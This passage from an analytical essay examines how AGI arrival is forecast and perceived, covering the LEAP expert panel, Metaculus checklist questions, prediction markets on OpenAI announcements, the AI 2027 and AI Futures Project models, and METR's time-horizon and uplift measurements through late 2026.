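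The institute corrected the label by early December 2025, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute's researchers defended the question to titotal, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which version came true, but anyone can count the panel's answers and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that if a stubborn panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is more useful to have that person predict what the other panelists will say. He also thought the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

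titotal suggested asking experts for their own probabilities first, then for the panel's most common answer, and then for the share of panelists who would agree with them if they turned out to be right. That seems better than the original, because it would separate what experts believe about AI from what they believe about each other. The institute would still be able to score the last two answers.

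### AI, the panel's membership, or its habits of speech

Wave 8's question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, since respondents estimate the probability that a majority will agree. But their answer still combines a forecast of AI with a forecast of the panel. titotal gives an example about the rapid scenario that also applies to AGI. If someone thinks the event has a 23% chance of happening, and that the panel would say yes 90% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't, then the chance that the panel says yes is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

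The answer alone doesn't show how likely the experts think AGI itself is. The 40% chance of agreement by 2050 could come from experts who give AGI a 27% chance by then and expect a panel slightly more careful than the one in that example, with 95% recognition and 20% false alarms. It could also come from experts who give AGI a 47% chance and expect a cautious panel, which would recognise it 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. This is a serious defect for forecasting when AGI will arrive, but a forecast of perception needs the combined figure, because a panel's agreement that AGI exists counts as perception even if the panel is wrong.

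Forecasts could depend heavily on who is on the panel. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) made its estimate in January 2023, less than three months after the tournament closed. It defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test, in which the AI must pass for a person who knows more than 95% of the population and can consult experts. Its eight participants gave an average probability of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their average 50% date was 2041, though some later accounts give 2043. The tournament's superforecasters, asked about an AI that passes a similar test and meets a few further requirements, gave a median date of 2060 and about a 5% chance by 2035.

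ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, and the further requirements would have made the tournament's date later. The forecasters also differed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Samotsvety's forecasters, unlike the superforecasters, were selected for interest in AI. Samotsvety gives a similar warning on its own page, and says that its record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year. Its views were also changing quickly. Its previous published estimate of this kind had given AGI only a 32% chance by late 2042.

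When opinion is divided, a majority vote is especially sensitive to who is on the panel. Suppose that 80% of LEAP's computer scientists and industry members came to think that AGI exists, but only 30% of its economists and policy specialists did. Of the 339 original experts, 52% would then agree. If the institute had recruited 30 more economists and policy specialists and 30 fewer from the other two groups, 48% would agree, and the question would not yet have resolved.

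So far LEAP's experts haven't divided this way. In the first three surveys, only 32 of 408 comparisons between professional groups showed a significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. But these were comparisons of forecasts, and the professions may disagree more when they judge a system that already exists, because a programmer and an economist will have seen it do different work.

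How panelists use the word "AGI" may affect the result more than who is on the panel. No panelist can compare a system with the best professionals in every desk job, so most would probably rely on a general impression and on whether their colleagues had started to use the word. Some would agree early because the label had become normal, and others would refuse it because they dislike the companies that promote it. The institute could measure the word's effect by giving a random half of the panel the description without it.

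The panel would also have to last long enough to answer. The institute planned to run LEAP for three years, until 2028, but the experts see only about a 20% chance that a majority will agree before 2039. If they are right, someone will probably have to recruit a new panel, and whoever does will have some influence over the date of majority agreement.

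## Metaculus: forecasts settled by a checklist

A forecasting question can avoid a panel's disagreements about the word "AGI" by listing tests a system must pass. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast world events, has had two such questions about general AI since 2020, and each has drawn more than 1,700 forecasters. Both questions are about capability, not perception, but people often quote the forecasts as the date AGI will arrive.

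### How Metaculus combines forecasts

When a question asks for a date, each participant spreads their probability over the possible years. Metaculus combines these forecasts and displays the community's median, along with the dates by which it sees a 25% and a 75% chance. Newer forecasts get more weight. As a rule of thumb, when n people have answered, about √n new forecasts can change the result substantially, so about 42 can move a median based on 1,800. Between 28 and 30 October 2025, the median for the easier question moved from 27 September 2027 to 17 October 2027.

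Metaculus scores forecasters on their accuracy over time, which gives them a reason to update their forecasts, as the technology news site The Decoder explains. They don't bet money. The incentive to update is weaker here, because both questions can stay open until about 2200 and forecasters get no final score until the questions resolve.

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. In November 2022 they gave general AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, Roser reports in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*. The superforecasters in that year's tournament had given 2060 for nearly the same list of conditions.

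### Two lists of conditions

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires an AI system to do four things a typical college graduate finds easy. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) followed seven months later with a harder list. Both require a single system to do everything on the list and to be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing as it works.

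| Condition | Can current systems do it? | Has anyone run the test as required? | Does the test still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | | | |
| Pass a Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Unclear against informed judges | Apparently not | No, the contest last ran in 2019 |
| Score 90% on a robust Winograd test | Almost certainly | Yes, on specially trained models | Yes |
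| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SATs | Yes, apart from the training limit | Apparently not with that limit | Yes, as old papers |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Unclear | Apparently not | Yes |
| **General AI** | | | |
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Unclear | Apparently not | No regular contest |
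| Assemble a complex 1:8 scale model car from instructions | No public demonstration | Apparently not | Yes, with any equivalent kit |
| Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | Yes on average, doubtful in every subject | Yes for the average | Yes, with errors |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Probably | Developers rarely report it now | Yes |

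The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing-test contest. Its silver award was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and nobody ever won it. The last contest took place a few months before Anthony's question opened, so somebody would now have to stage an equivalent. Metaculus administrators require informed judges who try to expose the machine, noting that the Loebner judges used to ask trick questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but that doesn't meet the condition because the test used five-minute chats with ordinary judges.

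In a Winograd test, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick thinks GPT-3 already passed this test and that only the Atari game remains. He probably overrates GPT-3, which scored close to 90% on the original, small set of sentences, but only about 78%, as reported by OpenAI, on Winogrande, the harder set that Anthony's question gives as an example. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande, and later models are much stronger.

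In 2023, GPT-4 comfortably beat the 75th percentile required by the SAT condition. But developers train their models on huge collections of web pages, which probably contain more than ten SAT papers, and outsiders can't check this. A specialised program had explored all of the Atari game by 2018, but only after far more than 100 hours of play.

The Turing test on the harder list has no ready substitute either. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted fifteen minutes and used only text. The closest planned test, which calls for two-hour interviews, is part of a bet about 2029 between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The MMLU condition may be impossible to meet. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU's virology questions in 2024 and found errors in 57% of them, so a system that knew virology perfectly could score below 75%.

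A question can still be settled if its test is missing or faulty. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the general AI question that can be settled in three ways: a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The answer is the date the public first learned of the system and its abilities, even if the verdict comes much later.

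### How the medians moved

At first, the forecast dates moved earlier very quickly. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website accompanying a book on the dangers of AI, gives median forecasts for general AI of 2049 as of 2021, 2037 as of 2022 and 2033 as of 2023. By early 2025 Metaculus showed April 2030, but the dates then began to move later.

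| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | 2 May 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In the year to July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved almost 16 months later, so the expected wait grew from 21 months to 25. AI improved a great deal in that time. Todd (2026) checks his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he was more optimistic than most, and he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

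Between July and 26 October 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved nearly a year earlier, and the median for general AI moved about two years earlier. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, which is an obvious possible cause, but two readings three months apart aren't enough to separate its effect from that of other news. Neither question had resolved by 26 October. The medians also predate the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before it happened.

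On 26 October the community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of having arrived by 23 September 2026, a date already past. Some of that probability may come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts. The rest makes sense if forecasters thought a system already announced, perhaps Astra, would later be found to qualify.

### Why a median can move later while AI improves

The passage of time explains part of the change. In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 28 December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches about 36% by late July 2026. A forecaster who learned only that no system had qualified by then would move the median to the date when the original forecast reached 68%, halfway between 36% and 100%. That date is about the middle of 2029. The actual median was August 2028, a smaller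 shift than the passage of time alone would justify, so the forecasters may well have counted the year's news about AI as progress towards meeting the checklist.

A single slow condition can also delay completion of the whole list. In the invented example below, a forecaster estimates the chance that a system will meet each of four conditions by the end of 2028, then estimates each chance again a year later.

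| Condition | First forecast | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun test | 90% | 99% |
| School mathematics | 90% | 99% |
| Atari game | 90% | 99% |
| Turing test with informed judges | 70% | 45% |
| **All four, if independent** | 51% | 44% |
| **All four, if fully correlated** | 70% | 45% |

AI has improved, so the chances of meeting three of the conditions rise from 90% to 99%. The chance of passing the Turing test falls from 70% to 45% because a year has passed without anyone organising one, although the machines are no worse at conversation. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four is the product of their chances, which falls from 0.9³ × 0.7 ≈ 0.51 to 0.99³ × 0.45 ≈ 0.44. If they are fully correlated, a system that meets the hardest condition also meets the others, so the overall chance equals the lowest of the four and falls from 70% to 45%. In both cases,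 the median moves from before the end of 2028 to after it.

The real conditions are partly correlated. Progress in AI helps with both mathematics and programming, but it does little to make somebody organise a contest. The degree of correlation matters a great deal for a long list. If four conditions each have an 84% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is about 50% if they are independent and 84% if they are fully correlated. Two people who agree about each condition can therefore have median dates that are years apart.

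Of the conditions for general AI, robotics is the most likely to take a long time to meet. The weak list doesn't include robotics, yet its median moved much further than the general AI median between summer 2025 and summer 2026. This could be because forecasters became less confident that anyone would stage the Turing test, though we can't tell forecasters' reasons from the medians.

### Too demanding and not demanding enough

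80,000 Hours argues that the general AI list is both too demanding and not demanding enough. The list includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do any remote job might still fail to meet the list. But none of its four conditions covers working independently on long projects or having new scientific insights, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

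The weak list is even easier to satisfy without general ability. A forum comment, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, gives the hypothetical example of training GPT-5 further on just SAT questions, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would count as one system, although the extra training would probably make it worse at other things. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which had very little play money in it, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not want to use the term AGI for the first system to meet the general AI list.

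By October 2026, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, yet no system had met all the conditions on either list. The missing condition on scientific insight has therefore not yet caused a false alarm, but the requirements for robotics and unusual tests may already be delaying a verdict.

The case for fixed conditions is that they prevent people from changing the standard after seeing the result. Once the four conditions are set, neither a critic who wants to dismiss a pass nor a company that wants to claim one can add or drop a condition. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, by contrast, resolved yes only if "industry experts" agreed. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased, and asked for a definition.

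That is a good reason to score forecasters with a checklist, but a much weaker reason to treat the result as the arrival of AGI. The authors chose tasks that seemed out of reach in 2020 and could not know which tasks would soon become trivial, which test would disappear, or which test would turn out to contain wrong answers.

### From weak AGI to superintelligence

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow weakly general AI. The median was about 42 months in a version of casens' question stored in November 2024, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in October 2026. The latest forecast gives a 25% chance that the interval is under 8.5 months and a 25% chance that it is over 117, nearly ten years.

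Adding 28 months to the median for weakly general AI gives January 2030. This date is rough, because two medians don't generally add up to the median of the total, and only 357 people had answered the question about the interval, compared with about 1,800 for weakly general AI. The date is also ten months before the median for general AI. A superintelligent system in Bostrom's sense should easily pass the written tests on the general AI list, so this order makes sense only if robotics comes last or the two groups of forecasters disagree.

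The interval can shrink even if people don't expect faster progress, because it starts only when a system meets the weak list. If AI keeps improving while nobody runs the Turing test, the interval starts later and gets shorter without superintelligence coming any sooner. The same sum gave July 2030 in October 2025, so the implied date for superintelligence moved by only about six months in a year.

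### Markets on a company's announcement

Some prediction markets let the company that builds the system decide whether it counts as AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a market that pays out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, with OpenAI as the source. In April 2026 the market's prices implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* shows that Polymarket, a large real-money prediction market, put the chance of an announcement before 2027 at 12% in early June.

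These prices depend on the company's incentives as well as its technology. Until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. A new contract removed that consequence, which could change the chance of an announcement even if no model had improved.

Even an announcement can be ambiguous. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was speaking for the company at its own event but presented this as a personal view. Four days later, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still referred to bets on what OpenAI would announce before 2027, which suggests that his remark hadn't settled them. Polymarket relies on a system called UMA, in which someone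 proposes an outcome and holders of a digital token vote if others dispute it. In a hard case, these token holders would decide what counts as an announcement.

Another Manifold market comes much closer to measuring perception. Every month, Manifold users vote on whether weak AGI exists, in a poll that defines AGI only by saying that a weak system needn't handle physical objects. Traders bet on whether voters will recognise superintelligence within six months of recognising AGI. When the market opened, a third of voters already said that weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a consensus by February 2025. Metaculus' checklist question on weak AGI was still unresolved twenty months after that date.

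If a company released a system that did every desk job superbly, but called it an assistant and never entered it in a Turing test, Manifold's users might soon vote that AGI exists. A market on whether the company would announce AGI would stay at no, and Metaculus' questions could stay open for years. If a weaker company announced AGI to attract investors, the announcement market would resolve yes even if nobody else agreed. The users' vote is the most relevant of these measures for forecasting perception, though it covers only people who use a prediction market.

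## AI 2027 and other forecasts drawn from capability trends

Some forecasters estimate when AI will reach a given level by extending a measured trend in its abilities. The Metaculus questions also concern when AI will reach a certain capability, but these forecasters publish their reasoning, so readers who doubt a date can identify the assumption they disagree with.

In this method, forecasters choose a measure of ability, estimate how fast it is growing, decide which value counts as a milestone, and add the delay between that milestone and any later one. They can use data to settle much of the first two steps, but they rely mostly on judgment for the last two because nobody has yet seen a machine reach these milestones.

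### From automated coder to superintelligence

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then AI research. The scenario has two endings, a slowdown and a race. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, which has kept revising the forecast.

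The title *AI 2027* is a poor guide to when its authors expected AGI. Eli Lifland, one of them, said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that when the scenario came out that April, 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability after 2030.

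The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's model. The project's forecasts now use four milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
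| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two definitions depend on what an employer would choose. An employer would notice if the AI couldn't do some essential part of the job, which a test might miss. But only the employer can know its own preference, and it may never have to choose. The last definition is close to Bostrom's.

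The time from automated coder to superintelligence depends on how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, the most important number for this is how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the ability to pick ideas and experiments worth pursuing. Kokotajlo's median for this number is 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Lifland wrote in a comment for the project that putting his number into Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens that time from 1 year to 1.75 years.

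### METR's time horizon

The project's original measure was METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs the model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

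chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the expert's time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), but recent growth has been faster. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. If growth is steady, the wait until the horizon reaches a target is

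months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting value)

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, the horizon would have to grow 167-fold, or double 7.4 times. The table gives the dates for that milestone and for one ten times as long.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
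|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 7.4 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 10.7 | Summer 2029 | Spring 2032 |

Raising the target tenfold delays the milestone by 13 months at the faster rate and by nearly two years at the slower one. METR's data don't show which target is right. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years for an automated coder, but cut this to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

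The table also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling took 4 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours after about 22 months and 20,000 hours only five months later. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. An infinite horizon could describe an AI that can do any task a person can, however long. Forecasters who look at the same points on METR's chart therefore disagree by years about when the horizon will reach a given length.

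### Measuring the help instead of the task

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called these "huge weaknesses" and added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is programmers' speed with AI divided by their speed without it, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

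The starting value is hard to measure. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With the other estimates unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, while 1.2 gives May 2029.

Forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is modest evidence, since the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the parameters.

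### How the dates moved

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates then moved earlier three times in a year.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
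| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to faster growth in METR's time horizons, results from new models, and Kokotajlo's lower threshold. It also mentions the commercial success of coding agents. The August change was small.

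The November change followed a METR report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

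In the update, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating from employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and most of the other methods gave the second half of 2027. These methods draw heavily on data about one company, so much of their evidence is the same.

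Outsiders can't check the most important part of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the shift was in the right direction but that some people shifted too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under".

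The project also grades its original scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the story's. It used a pace of about 65% in April 2026 and estimated 70–90% in August. At 75%, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 become 28, which moves the automated coder to about August 2027. In the project's August assessment, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the story, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. By November, the project judged that this contribution was five months ahead.

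AI 2027 predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and heavily prioritise computing power. Its authors concede that this has apparently not happened.

A well-founded forecast can change often, as long as the changes aren't predictable, and these weren't. The dates moved later in 2025 because the authors had lost confidence in early research speed-ups, then much earlier in 2026 because METR reported a speed-up. Both changes were reasonable responses to evidence. They also suggest that the real uncertainty is several years, whatever the current median, and that another report could move the dates in either direction.

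All these dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, which the project clarified in August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, and several rival companies supported him. Someone who accepts every number in the project's model but expects a slowdown should put the milestones later than the project does.

### Dates from people with a stake in them

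When *AI 2027* appeared, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

OpenAI has also set itself a target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. Unlike a forecast, a target may express ambition as much as expectation, and the company will decide whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's AI researcher might also fall well short of the project's SAR, which has to be worth more than the best human team.

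These companies need investors, and forecasting an early date makes their shares more attractive. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything they say, since the slowdown Amodei has called for would hold back his own products. The AI Futures Project gives company researchers' expectations a little weight, because if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt there would be one.

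The independent voices aren't fully independent either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. In November Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Most of the community still thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to take up AI safety as a career, and in the field they read the same reports and each other's reactions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgments would be.

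### Test tasks and real work

METR's original set of tasks has become too easy for the best models. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, starting the earlier calculation from 66 hours makes each date about ten months earlier, and starting from 5 hours makes each about five months later. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

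A noisy measure can understate progress as easily as overstate it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The full title of the METR post itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting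 harder to measure".

Critics have objected to the 50% success rate since METR first published its chart. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus calls the premise flawed and objects both to measuring difficulty by human working time and to the 50% mark. A worker who fails at half of all assignments is not much use unless someone can easily tell which half. Failures also compound over a long project. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of ten stages gets through all ten only 11% of the time, unless it can detect and correct its mistakes.

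METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate, as Witkin concedes in *Against the METR graph*. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, using it instead delays the forecast by 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at the fast rate. That answers part of the objection, although some jobs need far more than 80% reliability.

Witkin's stronger complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other autonomous agents, and only a few carry a penalty for mistakes. If models are improving faster at this kind of task than at ordinary work, a forecast based on the trend would give the wrong date even if the trend were measured perfectly.

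Companies have begun to publish figures on how AI performs in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that AI handles much shorter tasks inside those companies than the forecasts imply. He writes that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

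OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's research tasks.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures suggest a 50% horizon of two or three hours, well below the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released in February. This supports Naam on the horizon's length, but its growth looks faster than he suggests, because agents in October succeeded more often on the longer tasks (35%) than agents in March did on tasks half as long (23%). At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be right if agents have improved at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents.

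The forecast date depends heavily on whether the horizon for real work is only shorter than the horizon on tests or also grows more slowly. If it is only a quarter as long, forecasters should add two doublings, or eight months. If it also grows half as fast, every wait in the earlier table doubles.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up enough

The earliest dates depend on AI accelerating its own development, and a large gain for individual researchers can become a small gain overall. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet the company's measured progress had less than doubled. Self-reports may be inflated, but both figures could be accurate. If AI speeds up half of the work 12-fold and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes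 only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time at all, the pace would only double.

The main disagreement is whether AI will also take over the other half. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead at Anthropic, and some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates range from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models, and that people remain central. Lifland thinks a shortage of suitable training data might delay the milestones, and Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, allows for sequential steps that the model leaves out.

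Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, yet their headline dates are 13 years apart. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

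### What the trend leaves out

An extrapolation of this kind does not estimate when anyone will agree that the capability has arrived. The evidence may not even be public when the capability arrives. Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration there, and only the company and a handful of visitors had seen them in use.

People who do see the evidence may interpret it differently. After the METR report, Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher forward by about three years, while one sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much". LEAP's experts, surveyed before the report came out, gave a median of 2050 for majority agreement that AGI exists, assuming it comes this century. METR's chart can't show how much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from expecting slower progress and how much from expecting slower recognition.

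*AI 2027* included one forecast closely related to perception, which used a survey to measure how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project named this as its biggest predictive error, because the survey results had not moved while AI progress had kept up most of the predicted pace. The forecasters wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

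## September 2026: a company claims AGI and a government adopts the name "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI said he thought AGI had arrived, and the president of the United States ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Within days, terms for advanced AI appeared in many more headlines and official documents because of these statements. Neither statement came with evidence that many people had changed their minds about what AI can do, so the month is a good test of whether word counts measure perception well.

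### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave his personal view that AGI was here, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* also quotes his prediction that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

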